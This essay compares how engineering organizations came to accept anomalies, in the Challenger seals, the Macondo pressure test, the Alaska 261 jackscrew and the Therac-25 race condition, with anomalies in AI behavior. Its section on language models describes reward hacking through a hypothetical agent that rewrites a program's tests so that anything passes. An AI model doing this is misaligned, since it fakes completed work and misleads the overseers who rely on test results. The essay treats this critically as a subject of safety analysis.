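# Do anomalies in AI behavior resemble engineering anomalies with known failure physics?

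## What makes an anomaly seem normal, and what is failure physics?

Normalization of deviance occurs when a group comes to treat a departure from its own standard as acceptable because no disaster has followed. The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the term in a 1996 book about the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets. Engineers had been finding heat damage on the rubber seals in those joints for more than four years, but NASA had kept flying. Researchers have since applied the concept to many industries. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) apply it to AI companies. They concede that the failures of AI systems are more diffuse than an eroded seal, which an engineer can measure.

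An anomaly is an observation that departs from what the design or specification led people to expect. An anomaly in a machine has a physical cause that an engineer can in principle work out. But there is no agreed explanation of why language models, the programs behind systems such as ChatGPT and Claude, misbehave. (Misbehavior here means conduct that a model's developer or user did not want and would have forbidden, with no implication about intention.) Without an agreed explanation, do people come to accept misbehavior as normal more quickly, more slowly, or through a different process?

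Lacking a theory of a fault could make people either less or more likely to accept an anomaly. They cannot calculate a reassuring margin, so they may stay worried. But they also have trouble telling a grave anomaly from a harmless quirk, or knowing whether a fix removed the cause or only the symptom. This matters for deciding where safety work should go. If people accept anomalies because they misunderstand the machine, a better science of models is a remedy. But better science may mostly give people more persuasive justifications if schedules and chains of command lead them to accept anomalies regardless of what they understand.

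### The seals that were not meant to burn

Each shuttle booster was a stack of steel segments full of solid fuel. Where two segments met, the rim of one slotted into a channel in the other, and two rubber O-rings closed the gap, the second as a backup for the first. Technicians packed putty into the joint to keep the burning gas away from the rubber. At ignition, the rising pressure would push the putty inward, compressing the air in front of it, and the air would force the first ring tightly into the gap.

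Under that theory, the rubber rings should not have burned. In *An Accident Rooted in History*, a chapter of its 1986 report, the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, expected hot gas to touch the rings at all.

The first trouble came in 1977, before any flight, when engineers filled a booster case with water at about one and a half times its working pressure. The joint opened under load by as much as 52 thousandths of an inch, although the analysis had predicted it would close. Thiokol's engineers did not think this would cause significant problems, but Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable".

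The shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, eroded a ring to a depth of 0.053 inches, the deepest erosion ever found on the first ring of a joint between segments in a recovered booster. Nobody reported the erosion at the top-level review for the next flight or gave it a number in Marshall's system for tracking problems. A year later Marshall's managers accepted what Ray had been arguing since the 1970s, that once pressure had built up, the opening of the joint could leave the second ring useless as a backup. They reclassified the joint as one whose failure could by itself destroy the vehicle. In March 1983 NASA headquarters waived the rule that required a backup, but several of the managers involved still believed that the joint had one in all but the worst cases.

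Then, in February 1984, a flight returned with damage to two rings. Thiokol calculated that a jet of gas could erode at most 0.090 inches of rubber. In a laboratory test, a ring with 0.095 inches cut away had still held against 3,000 pounds per square inch. The conclusion in Marshall's problem report was that the erosion was "not a constraint to future launches". Reviewers formally accepted "the possibility of some O-ring erosion", and the next flight went ahead. The original standard of no erosion had in practice become a limit of 0.090 inches, and an engineer could cite a calculation and a test to support it.

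Engineers did look for the cause of the erosion. Thiokol traced it to small holes blown in the putty, which focused the hot gas into a jet. By the spring of 1984, engineers at both Thiokol and Marshall suspected that NASA's leak test, which forced air through the joint, was making the holes. The flight record fits this suspicion fairly well. The first nine flights, when the test pressure was 50 or 100 pounds per square inch, produced one damaged ring in the joints between segments. After NASA raised the pressure to 200, more than half the missions showed some damage or leakage there.

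So the engineers had part of a causal account, which is an explanation of what produced the damage and what change would have prevented it, but not enough to predict how bad the next case would be. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003), which examined the loss of a second shuttle and compared the two histories, wrote, "Engineers understood what was happening, but they never understood why."

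### Acceptance without rule-breaking

Vaughan (2004) recounts in *Theorizing disaster* that she chose Challenger as a case of organizational misconduct, picked three of the most controversial rule violations the Commission had reported, and found in the archive that all three actions complied with NASA's rules. She gave up the obvious explanation she had started with, that managers under schedule pressure broke the rules and hid the danger.

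Outsiders misunderstood the terms NASA used for handling risk. In 1985, after extensive damage on one mission, NASA placed a "launch constraint" on the boosters, and a project manager then waived it before each remaining flight of the year. Members of the Commission took "waive" to mean "ignore" and were visibly angry. At NASA, a waiver was a signed document recording that engineers had carried out the extra review that a launch constraint required and had justified an exception. The phrase "acceptable risk" also shocked the Commission, but it appeared on the charts for components all over the shuttle. A NASA paper written before the first launch had prescribed the phrase because the vehicle was experimental and some risk would remain after every precaution, so engineers had to decide each time whether they could accept the remaining risk.

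Vaughan found a sequence within those procedures that repeated from launch to launch. Engineers identified damage as a signal of danger, analyzed it, and reclassified it as an acceptable risk. The first such decision set a numerical standard, which became a precedent when the next flight returned safely. Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules* quotes the 1996 book as saying that engineers and managers carried on "as if nothing was wrong when they continually faced evidence that something was wrong."

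Vaughan's *System Effects* distinguishes several patterns that made evidence of danger less alarming to NASA's staff, even though they saw it directly. When one flight had damage and the next had none, the latest fix seemed to have worked. When damage had a freak cause, it seemed unlikely to recur. Once damage became frequent, its regularity suggested that the machine was behaving as predicted. None of these readings requires stupidity, and each is fairly natural for someone who considers the flights one at a time.

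Two features of the organization sustained these interpretations. First, managers and engineers both regarded trade-offs among cost, schedule and safety as a routine part of the job. A booster manager told Vaughan that he had spent far more time on parachutes, because a failed parachute would sink an expensive booster, while "we were just eroding O-rings". Second, the ordinary division of labor caused information to be lost, which Vaughan calls structural secrecy. Engineers at the lowest level of review argued for whole days over thick packages of charts, but by the top level this material had been cut to two pages, covered in ten minutes.

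Vaughan also holds that managers and engineers agreed on flying until the night before the accident, and that the engineers who opposed the last launch had produced the charts that justified the earlier ones. The Presidential Commission documented more friction than that suggests. A Marshall memorandum of January 1979 called Thiokol's position on the joint "completely unacceptable", and Ray was still disputing Thiokol's measurements in 1984. Both accounts can be true, since an engineer can dispute a measurement and still regard the flight as an acceptable risk. But NASA's acceptance of the risk did coexist with a long technical dispute about the joint.

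### The "safety factor of three"

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report, the physicist and Commission member Richard Feynman criticized how officials had justified continuing to fly after a mission in January 1985. On that mission, gas had eroded a ring to a depth of one-third of its radius. An experiment had shown that a ring failed only when cut to a depth of one full radius, so officials concluded that they had "a safety factor of three."

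Feynman's first objection was that the depth of erosion in the O-rings did not measure how safe they were. A safety factor is surplus strength that covers unexpected loads and hidden flaws in the material. An engineer may, for example, choose bridge beams that can bear three times the expected load. If the expected load then cracks a beam one-third of the way through, the design has failed, because it called for no cracks under that load. It would be wrong to say that two-thirds of the margin is left. The O-rings, likewise, were not designed to erode. The erosion showed that something was happening which the designers had not foreseen, and the depth it had reached did not limit how far it could go next time.

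His second objection is to the mathematics. Thiokol and NASA had a model that predicted erosion. It began respectably, by working out how much heat a stream of gas would deliver to the rubber. To get from heat to lost rubber, it used a formula borrowed from data on a similar material:

$$\text{erosion} \propto (\text{heat})^{0.58}$$

Feynman wrote of the erosion model, "There is nothing much so wrong with this as believing the answer!" Its exponent was the one that best fit a cloud of points, some at twice the fitted value and others at half of it, so an erosion twice as deep as predicted would not have been surprising for this reason alone. The strength of the gas jet was also unpredictable, because it depended on the holes in the putty.

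The scatter looks worse next to NASA's other margin. The predicted maximum was 0.090 inches, and a ring had held in a test at 0.095, which leaves a margin of a little over 5 percent. The ring's true limit was somewhere above 0.095. It seems likely that the 0.090 came from the same sort of calculation, though the Commission's chapter does not settle this. If so, a twofold error would be many times larger than the margin.

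Both margins measured only how much rubber a jet could remove. A ring can also fail because it is too stiff to spring into the gap, and cold makes rubber stiff. The Presidential Commission noted that when engineers analyzed the backup ring in 1982 and 1983, they considered the geometry of the joint but not the effect of temperature on the ring's resilience. After the cold launch of January 1985, engineers saw that they needed temperature data, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the task remained a low priority because the damage fell within past experience and such cold seemed unlikely to return. On the eve of the Challenger launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying below 53°F, the joint temperature on the January 1985 flight, but they had no test results to support that limit. The joint was at about 31°F when Challenger lifted off.

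Feynman compared the practice to Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next. Vaughan rejects the comparison because NASA's staff believed, based on analysis, that they were safe. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board also rejects it, because a roulette player knows death may be imminent. The board's agreement adds less support than it seems to, since Vaughan worked for the board and wrote a chapter of its report. Roulette is a poor description of what the engineers believed, which is what Vaughan and the board object to, but a fair description of how little the engineers could learn from past successes about a process they did not understand.

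### Mode, mechanism and physics

What would it have taken to understand it? Reliability engineers keep apart three ideas that ordinary speech runs together, and a paper clip is enough to show them. Bend one back and forth and after a while it snaps. The snapping is the failure mode, the form in which the failure appears. The failure mechanism is the process that produces it, in this case metal fatigue: each bend deforms the wire slightly, and small cracks start and grow until too little metal is left to hold. Failure physics is a tested account of the mechanism that predicts when, and under what conditions, the wire will break. For sharp bends such an account exists. The number of bends $N$ that a metal survives falls as the permanent strain $\Delta\varepsilon$ in each bend rises, roughly as

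$$N \approx C\,(\Delta\varepsilon)^{-k}$$

where $C$ and $k$ depend on the metal and $k$ is commonly between about 1.4 and 2. Halve the strain and the clip lasts somewhere between two and a half and four times as long.

This is also a curve fitted to data, so curve fitting alone can't have been the problem. The difference is in the testing. Engineers have measured the constants on the metals they use, over the range of strains they expect, and they know how widely individual samples vary. Thiokol's exponent came from another material, and the damage it was used to predict depended on holes in putty that nobody could forecast.

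In its list of critical parts, NASA gave the booster joint's failure mode as leakage. Erosion by a jet of gas was one mechanism, and loss of resilience in the cold was another. Nobody at the time knew the physics of either, though it was knowable. This complicates any simple contrast between engineering and AI, because the booster joint is the founding example of normalization of deviance.

Failure physics can also justify living with an anomaly. Feynman's second example is cracks in the turbine blades of the shuttle's main engines. US aviation regulators counted any crack as a failure and certified an engine for a given time only if two samples had run twice as long without one. On the shuttle's fuel pump, the earliest cracks turned up after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, and NASA set the blades' limit at that same time. The last inspection to find no cracks had been at 1,100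 seconds, so they could have started at any point in between, and later experiments found some at 1,150. NASA then argued that only a complete fracture should count as a failure, and that inspections between flights would catch a crack because it takes time to grow. NASA therefore treated the cracks as a maintenance problem.

Feynman's comment on this is "This may in fact be true." If engineers know how fast a crack grows, they can fly with small cracks and replace the blade in time, and that need not count as deviance. Regulators were considering rules of this kind, but only for cases that engineers had analyzed with known models, within the range of past experience, and with thoroughly tested materials. The shuttle engine met none of these conditions. An outside observer may not be able to tell a justified tolerance from an unjustified one, because in both cases people see a crack and fly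 anyway.

### How a language model comes to behave as it does

The core of a language model is a very large set of numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, rather than mechanical parts such as blades and seals. The model uses these numbers to turn a stretch of text into a prediction of what comes next. Developers start with arbitrary numbers and a huge amount of text. The training program repeatedly hides the next word or fragment of a word, compares the model's prediction with the real one, and adjusts all the numbers slightly to make the correct one more probable. After trillions of these steps, the model can continue almost any text plausibly.

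Developers turn this into something useful through further training, first on examples of good answers and then with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a scoring procedure grades each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. The score may come from human raters, another model, or an automatic check such as whether code runs. Nobody writes down the rule that the model will follow in a given situation. Developers do write specifications of how they want the model to behave, and an anomaly in a language model is usually a departure from one of these. But they have no equivalent of the booster drawings, from which an engineer could work out what each part should do under load.

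Many current systems are agents, meaning language models that carry out tasks by using software tools to open files, run commands or visit websites. Before it acts or answers, an agent often generates a chain of thought, a text in which it works through the problem. Developers read these texts for clues about why the agent did what it did. An O-ring provides no such evidence, though how far these texts reveal the real causes is disputed.

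Reward hacking is earning a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. Suppose an agent has to repair a program, and its score depends on whether the program passes a set of tests. The agent can either repair the program or rewrite the tests so that anything passes. Both get the same score, and reinforcement learning strengthens whichever behavior earned it.

The engineers' distinctions partly apply to this example. The failure mode is an altered test file, and a plausible mechanism is that earlier training rewarded similar shortcuts. If developers removed the tasks that allow such shortcuts, trained the model again and found that the tampering disappeared, they would have a causal account of it. With failure physics, they could also predict how often a given model will tamper, on which tasks, and after how much training of what kind. In 1984, Thiokol's engineers had a causal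 account but not failure physics. They had good reason to blame the leak test for the holes in the putty, but they could not predict how deep the next jet would cut.

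## What did the anomalies in drilling, aviation and radiotherapy mean?

The shuttle engineers understood only part of the physics of their booster joint. The crew of the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon needed little more than the physics of water in a pipe to interpret their warning, but on the evening of 20 April 2010 they explained away a reading that meant their well was leaking. The well blew out that night and the rig exploded. The warnings from a worn part in an airliner's tail and from a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine were harder to interpret, though an engineer could in principle have worked out what they meant.

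### The well that would not stay at zero

BP had finished drilling its Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and wanted to close it temporarily so the rig could leave for another job. Fresh cement at the bottom and a tall column of heavy drilling mud held back high-pressure oil and gas. Before leaving, the crew would replace much of the mud with seawater, which is lighter, so the cement would have to hold by itself.

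A negative pressure test simulates that moment. The crew lowers the pressure inside the well, closes the valves and watches for pressure or flow. If the cement is sound, the pressure stays at zero and nothing flows out. If the pressure climbs, oil or gas is getting in. Of the three pressure tests the crew ran that day, only this one could check the cement at the bottom.

The crew could watch the well through two pipes, the drill pipe and a narrower one called the kill line. When the fluid in a pipe is still, the gauge at the top reads

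$$p_{\text{gauge}} = p_{\text{well}} - \rho g h$$

where $p_{\text{well}}$ is the pressure in the well at some depth, $\rho$ is the density of the fluid in the pipe, $g$ is the strength of gravity and $h$ is the height of the fluid above that depth. If both pipes hold seawater and both open into the same well, everything on the right-hand side is the same for each, so the two gauges have to agree. The *Chief Counsel's Report* of the national commission that investigated the spill compares the pipes to two straws in one glass of water. It gives these readings, in pounds per square inch (psi):

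| Time | What the crew did | What they observed | What a sound, properly prepared well would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4:53 pm | Closed a rubber seal around the drill pipe | 2,325 psi on the drill pipe | About 700 psi less |
| 4:55 pm | Opened the kill line to the well | Drill pipe rose to 1,400, kill line fell to 645 | 1,250 on both |
| 4:58 pm | Let fluid out of the drill pipe | Pressure stuck at 260, then rose to 1,262 | 0, and no rise |
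| 5:26 pm | Let fluid out again | About 15 barrels came out; pressure reached 0, then rose to 773 | Three to five barrels, and no rise |
| 5:53 pm | Let fluid out through the kill line | Drill pipe fell to 0, then rose to 1,400 | 0, and no rise |
| 7:15 pm | Watched the kill line for 30 minutes | Kill line at 0, drill pipe still at 1,400 | 0 on both |

The earliest of these readings had a fairly harmless explanation. At about 5:10 the crew saw the fluid level dropping in the riser, the wide pipe that joins the wellhead to the rig, because fluid was leaking down past the rubber seal. They tightened the seal. After that, only failed cement could explain the extra fluid and the returning pressure. Later analysis showed that 1,400 psi was roughly the pressure the reservoir would have produced at the surface with no cement at the bottom.

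Jason Anderson, a drilling supervisor for the rig's owner, Transocean, offered another explanation, the "bladder effect", in which heavy mud in the riser pressed down on the rubber seal and the seal passed the pressure on to the fluid underneath. According to BP's witnesses, Anderson told BP's two well site leaders, who had the final decision on whether the test had passed, that "this happens all the time." Every expert the commission's lawyers consulted said there is no such effect. Even if there were, it would not have explained the reading, because pressure of that kind would have disappeared once the crew released it, and the pressure on the rig came back each time.

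The record of this conversation comes only from three BP witnesses, and Transocean disputes their accounts. The Transocean men mainly involved died in the explosion.

Donald Vidrine, one of the BP leaders, was uneasy and kept bringing up the 1,400 psi on the drill pipe until, by his own account, the crew found it "humorous". He insisted on repeating the test on the kill line. The gauge there stayed at zero, and everyone apparently accepted this as proof of good cement, even though the drill pipe still showed 1,400 psi. But the gauge would also read zero if the line were blocked. BP had pumped in 454 barrels of a thick fluid made from leftover material for plugging leaks, more than twice the usual volume. It believed that once the fluid had been through the well, it could legally dump it overboard instead of shipping it ashore as hazardous waste. The supplier had warned that the fluid might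 set in narrow passages, and the kill line was about three inches wide. Some of the fluid had leaked below the seal and may have clogged the line, but a closed valve or frozen gas could also have blocked it, and nobody will ever know which did.

The easiest check would have been to calculate beforehand what pressures or volumes to expect. Nobody on the rig had done this, although other BP well site leaders did it routinely. The crew could also have pumped the thick fluid out and started again, or called the engineers onshore. Shortly before 9 pm, Mark Hafle, a senior BP engineer, telephoned from Houston with the rig's data on his screen. Vidrine told him there had been problems with the test and that they were resolved.

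Neither BP nor Transocean had a standard procedure for the test, and the regulator did not require one. BP's instructions to the crew gave no criteria for passing or failing, so the men had to decide what 1,400 psi meant after they had seen it. By then, a failed test would have required more work on a well that everyone thought was finished. The commission's lawyers concluded that the men had assumed the cement was good and kept testing and explaining the results until they had convinced themselves that it was.

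It is less clear that this was normalization of deviance in Vaughan's sense. The test lasted one afternoon, and nobody has produced records of earlier wells where crews saw such a reading and came to no harm. But Anderson appealed to that kind of history, and his claim was enough for the reading to be accepted. Vidrine's colleague Robert Kaluza later told BP's investigators that if Anderson had seen the effect so often, it must be real.

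### Seven thousandths of an inch

Waiting overnight would have settled the question at Macondo. The wear on Alaska Airlines Flight 261 took more than two years to become fatal, and mechanics had measured it with a precise instrument.

The aircraft, an MD-83 jet, crashed into the Pacific off California on 31 January 2000. A small wing on the tail tilts to hold the nose up or down. A motor tilts it by turning a long steel screw, the jackscrew, through a threaded nut. The designers intended the nut to wear instead of the screw, with grease between them to slow the wear. As the nut's threads thin, a gap opens, and mechanics measure how far the parts can move within it, a distance called the end play. A new assembly has less than 0.010 inches of end play, according to an investigator's account in AVM Magazine, and mechanics must replace the assembly if the end play exceeds 0.040 inches.

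In September 1997 a lead mechanic at the airline's base in Oakland found that wear had brought this aircraft's end play to its limit. NNBW's *Suspect part on doomed plan fell barely short of requiring regular tests* reports that the mechanics recommended a new assembly but were told to evaluate the part again. The work card, which the aviation website Code7700 reproduces, records a new end play of 0.033 inches and adds, "Rechecked five times with same result." The airline put the aircraft back into service. Federal investigators later examined whether someone had manipulated the second result. That possibility is hard to dismiss because the new figure spared the airline a repair, but an honest reading of 0.033 would have led to the same decision.

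The number meant less physically than the argument about it suggests. At the 0.040-inch limit, a nut has lost only about 22 percent of the thickness of its threads, according to *Loss of Control and Impact with Pacific Ocean, Alaska Airlines Flight 261* (2003), the final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board. The threads recovered from the sea had lost about 90 percent before the rest sheared off. Since 22 percent corresponds to between 0.030 and 0.037 inches of wear, 90 percent is between about 0.12 and 0.15 inches. The nut must therefore have lost about a tenth of an inch in the 28 months after the check, far more than the 0.007-inch difference between the two readings in 1997.

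So the size of the gap in 1997 was not in itself dangerous. The danger was in how fast it was growing. The time left before failure is

$$t = \frac{w_{\text{fail}} - w_{\text{now}}}{r}$$

where $w_{\text{fail}}$ is the wear at which the threads give way, $w_{\text{now}}$ is the present wear and $r$ is the rate of wear. BTW Media, summarizing the NTSB's findings, puts the average rate after 1997 at roughly ten times what engineers expected, which cuts $t$ to a tenth. Measuring the gap five times in one visit can catch a careless reading. It can't reveal $r$, because that takes two measurements some months apart.

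The nut wore so fast because it lacked grease. The FAA's *McDonnell Douglas MD-83*, an accident summary by the US aviation regulator, notes that dry residue had plugged the passage that carries grease to the threads. With FAA approval, the airline had also lengthened the interval between greasings, which had once been about 500 flight hours, and the interval between end-play checks. The NTSB's statement of probable cause named both extensions as contributing factors, and a later NTSB letter explained that the longer interval between checks had let the wear run to failure with no opportunity to detect it. The two changes were worse together because less frequent greasing made rapid wear more likely, and only frequent checks would have revealed it.

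Everyone who accepted "within limits" assumed, without saying so, that the nut was getting its grease. A second measurement a few months later would have tested that assumption, as would checking whether fresh grease was reaching the threads. NNBW reports that a slightly higher reading in 1997 would have required the airline to monitor the part closely. A very small difference in the gap therefore determined whether the airline had to take the repeat measurements that could have shown how fast the nut was wearing.

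The science behind this failure was already known. An NTSB investigation group collected a 1967 memorandum from the manufacturer, Douglas, about excessive wear of this kind of screw and nut. After the crash, the FAA ordered every operator of the type to inspect its jackscrews, and AVM Magazine reports that two more Alaska aircraft, and no other airline's, had severely worn nuts. That suggests the problem was the airline's maintenance rather than a defect in one nut. The board also criticized the design, which had nothing to save the aircraft if the threads failed. But The Seattle Times' *NTSB blames Alaska, FAA in Flight 261 crash* (2002) describes a fierce debate before the board settled for asking the FAA to look for a fail-safe device and require it if practical.

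### A low reading from an enormous dose

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine for cancer, built by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Hospitals in the United States and Canada installed eleven of them. Between 1985 and 1987, the machines gave massive overdoses to six patients. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs what happened from court testimony, letters and regulators' files.

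The machine could treat patients with a beam of electrons or with X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired electrons at a metal target and evened out the X-rays with a cone-shaped filter, which absorbed most of the beam. X-ray treatment therefore needed an electron current about a hundred times stronger than electron treatment did. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam for each kind of treatment. If the machine used the strong current while the turntable was set for electrons, the full beam reached the patient. Earlier machines had mechanical devices to prevent this, but AECL had replaced many of them with software checks.

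In July 1985 a radiotherapy machine in Hamilton, Ontario, stopped five seconds into a treatment and displayed "no dose". The operator pressed the key to proceed, as was usual, and did so again each time the machine stopped. AECL, the manufacturer, later estimated that the patient had received between 13,000 and 17,000 rads of radiation, compared with about 200 in a typical treatment. AECL could not reproduce the fault. It suspected that one of the three small switches that sensed the turntable's position had briefly failed, but its tests of the switch were inconclusive, and it told the US Food and Drug Administration that it "cannot be firm on the exact cause". The company redesigned the switch arrangement anyway and told hospitals that its analysis showed an improvement of "at least five orders of magnitude", or a factor of 100,000.

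Leveson, in *Safeware*, guesses that AECL reached this figure by multiplying the small chance of a switch failure by the chance that other safeguards would fail too. Whatever the method, the claim covered only the routes to an accident that the engineers had included. Suppose there are two such routes, one through the hardware and one through the software:

$$P(\text{overdose}) \approx P_{\text{hardware}} + P_{\text{software}}$$

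Suppose, for illustration, that hardware faults cause one overdose in a million treatments and software faults cause one in ten thousand. Making the hardware 100,000 times safer would then lower the total risk by about 1 percent. AECL had explicitly left programming errors out of its earlier safety analysis, reasoning that extensive testing had reduced them. It also noted that software does not wear out, which is true but does not protect against errors present from the start.

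The figure soon affected a diagnosis. In December 1985, a machine that already had the new switches burned a patient in Yakima, Washington, leaving striped marks on her skin. Hospital staff looked for other causes and X-rayed her heating pad, but its wires did not match the stripes. AECL replied that no malfunction of the machine could have produced the damage, and the staff recorded the cause as unknown. The hospital's physicist later wrote that they had believed AECL because of the claimed factor of 100,000.

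On 21 March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons, quickly corrected it and started the beam. The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54". A sheet on the machine listed this as "dose input 2", and the hospital had nothing that explained it further. An AECL technician later testified that it meant a dose either too high or too low. The dose display showed 6 units delivered of the 202 she had requested, and she pressed the key to proceed. By then the patient had already received a huge overdose, and he died of its effects five months later.

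The overdose itself caused the low reading. The radiation was so intense that it saturated the sensors measuring the beam, and they registered a small dose. An operator who trusted the display would conclude that the patient needed more.

She also had good reason to regard such a stop as routine. Operators were used to frequent malfunctions that did patients no harm, and a therapist at another clinic reported about 40 low-dose stops on some days. This is much closer to normalization of deviance than the afternoon at Macondo, because the machine repeatedly departed from its specification without harm and pressing a key became the accepted response.

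AECL's engineers spent a day at Tyler but could not reproduce the fault. They suggested that the patient had received an electric shock. An independent firm found no electrical fault, and the hospital, convinced that the machine was working properly, put it back into use on 7 April. The firm's test had brought no one closer to the real cause, but it seems to have reassured people. Four days later the same operator made the same correction, saw Malfunction 54 again and heard her patient moaning for help. That patient died within three weeks.

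The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, took the machine out of service and worked with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had typed. After much effort, they reproduced the message. The fault appeared only when someone edited the prescription quickly, and Hager had to practice before he could type fast enough to cause it at will. He then measured a dose of more than 4,000 rads. AECL had failed to reproduce the fault on its own machine until Hager told its engineer to type quickly. The company then measured 25,000 rads.

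In outline, the software did the following:

1. One part of the program stored the operator's choice of X-rays or electrons in the computer's memory.
2. A second part read the stored choice, set the beam for it and began adjusting the machine's magnets, which took about eight seconds.
3. If the operator corrected the choice after the second part had finished reading it, that part did not look again.
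4. A third part, which moved the turntable, did pick up the correction.

The beam was then set for X-rays and the turntable for electrons, and the program did not check that the two agreed. Programmers call this kind of fault a race condition because the result depends on which of several simultaneous processes finishes first.

A fault in the machine's logic therefore caused the Tyler deaths. No part had cracked or worn, so a mechanic would have found nothing wrong, and there was no gradual change to measure, such as the thinning of a thread. But the same keystrokes at the same speed reproduced the fault, which allowed Hager to find a cause that AECL's engineers had declared impossible.

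An older model, the Therac-20, had the same software error. Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, noticed that its fuses blew whenever a new class of students began to use it, and worked out that their unusual ways of editing a prescription set off the error. Independent circuits kept the beam from turning on, so for years the fault had been only a nuisance, and Borger's clinic had tolerated it. The Therac-25 lacked that safeguard. Knowing that an anomaly was harmless on one machine is not much use without knowing why. In *The Therac-25*, a retrospective written thirty years later, Leveson adds that software now often controls such hardware backups where they survive.

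### Three senses of "known"

When people say after an accident that the cause was known, they may mean that science could explain it, that the people making the decisions had that explanation, or that those people applied it correctly to what they saw. The drilling, aviation and radiotherapy cases differ in all three respects.

| Case | Known to science? | Known to the people present? | Correctly applied? |
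|---|---|---|---|
| Macondo | Yes. The pressure of a column of fluid is elementary physics | Partly. The crew knew the signs of oil or gas entering a well, but had no training in interpreting this test | No. They set aside one gauge in favor of the other |
| Alaska 261 | Yes. The manufacturer had written about excessive wear in 1967 | Partly. Mechanics knew the gap and its limit, but not that the threads were short of grease | Only in part. They compared the gap with the limit and did not check the rate |
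| Therac-25 | In general, yes. Programmers understood race conditions, but nobody had found this one | No. Operators had an unexplained code, and the manufacturer denied that an overdose was possible | Not until Hager reproduced the fault |

The middle column is not clear-cut, because it depends on who counts as "the people present". Engineers in Houston could have interpreted the Macondo readings, and one of them had the data in front of him. BP as a company knew what the readings meant, in the sense that it employed people who would have recognized it. The men in the drilling cabin did not know, or not securely. Kaluza was still calling the test result "rock solid" a week after the explosion, when he no longer had a schedule to keep, which points more to real misunderstanding than to pretence under pressure.

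People can also fail to apply what they know without being careless. Transocean argued that its men were tradesmen who could not have been expected to interpret a complicated test. The commission's lawyers answered that the company trusted the same men to spot oil or gas entering a well during drilling, which is harder than spotting it in a controlled test. Both arguments have some merit. The crew had the relevant skill, but the sign appeared during a test that everyone regarded as a formality before the next job.

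The distinction affects what a remedy can achieve. The crew at Macondo needed a calculation and a rule, fixed in advance, for when to stop, and better science would not have helped them. The staff at Yakima reasoned quite well from the information they had, but they needed to know that Hamilton had already reported an overdose. The shuttle's engineers, by contrast, needed new tests, which no amount of consultation inside NASA could have replaced.

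### When the accepted theory is wrong

In all three cases, someone could have caught the error using existing knowledge. The sociologist John Downer argues that some accidents can't be caught this way. He writes in *Anatomy of a Disaster* (2010) that most disaster researchers assume failures result from errors that people could in principle have foreseen. But engineers can never test a machine in every condition it will meet. They have to rely on theories and on tests that only approximate real conditions, and some of those theories will be false even though the evidence at the time supports them. A machine built on such a theory can fail even when everyone has reasoned well, which Downer calls an "epistemic accident".

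His example is Aloha Airlines Flight 243. On 28 April 1988, a Boeing 737 was flying between Hawaiian islands at 24,000 feet. An eighteen-foot strip of its fuselage tore away, exposing passengers in their seats to the open air. One flight attendant was swept out and died. The pilots landed the aircraft. Investigators found that salt water had crept between bonded layers of the aluminum skin, corroding them and forcing them apart. This put extra stress on the rivets, and metal fatigue cracked the sheets.

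Engineers already knew that the skin of some early 737s was prone to cracking, but they had two reasons not to be alarmed. They believed cracks grew slowly enough for routine inspections to find them in time, and the fuselage was designed to fail safely if an inspection missed one. Its skin was divided into panels ten inches square, with reinforcing straps along the edges to divert a spreading crack. A tear was supposed to open one panel like a flap, let the air out gently and stop. The designers had allowed for a tear of up to 40 inches across two panels, based on an estimate of the damage from a broken engine blade.

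On Aloha 243 the tear did not stop. The fuselage's straps were designed to contain a tear from a single hole made by a blade in sound metal, and they probably failed because corrosion and fatigue had weakened the skin and the rivets around it. Whatever the exact sequence, the theory of how the fuselage would fail was wrong. An inspector who saw a small crack before the flight and applied the theory correctly would have concluded that it posed no immediate danger.

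At Macondo, a call to Houston would probably have saved the well, because the engineers there knew better than the crew. The designers of the 737 would have explained the straps confidently to anyone who called, because they held the false belief themselves. In Downer's scheme, accidents like the 737's are also likely to recur until engineers revise the theory, since every aircraft of the type is built on the same false belief. Here he differs from Charles Perrow, a sociologist who traced some disasters to chance combinations of trivial faults. Such a combination is unlikely to happen twice and teaches engineers little, while from an epistemic accident they learn that something they believed was false.

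The NTSB blamed deficient maintenance at Aloha, which makes the accident sound more like Alaska 261 than like a revolution in engineering. Downer replies that close study of any technical work finds it messier than the official picture, that the airline said it had complied with every requirement, and that few if any penalties followed. Still, better inspections might have found the cracks in time, regardless of how the straps performed. The accident seems to have required both poor detection and a false theory of what would happen if detection failed. Downer's claim that the theory was false is well supported, but the claim that the accident was unavoidable is less so.

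After an accident, the people responsible have an interest in saying that their false belief was well founded and that nobody could have known better. One reasonable test is whether anyone had checked the belief under the conditions in which it later failed. AECL's switch theory does badly on this test because the company had never reproduced the fault it claimed to have fixed. The fail-safe fuselage does better because its designers had explicitly considered large tears, though with a different cause.

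It is hard to say how common epistemic accidents are. In *Rational Accidents*, Downer extends the argument to nuclear reactors and other machines that must almost never fail, and holds that even rigorous assessment of them can miss errors. In *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, he treats a simple, preventable mistake in manufacturing or maintenance as an anomaly in modern aviation. If so, false theories may account for a growing share of the accidents that remain. But inadequate greasing, a simple maintenance mistake, caused the crash of Alaska 261 twelve years after Aloha 243.

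### How far can people interpret an engineering anomaly?

Investigators could eventually explain all four anomalies, and to that extent the premise that engineering anomalies are interpretable holds. But the work needed to interpret them varied widely. The Macondo anomaly required a few minutes of arithmetic, and the jackscrew required a second measurement some months after the first. At Tyler, the explanation required a determined physicist, a lot of typing practice, and an operator with an exact memory, and two patients had received fatal overdoses before the physicist began. The anomaly on the 737 was understood only after the aircraft lost a large part of its fuselage.

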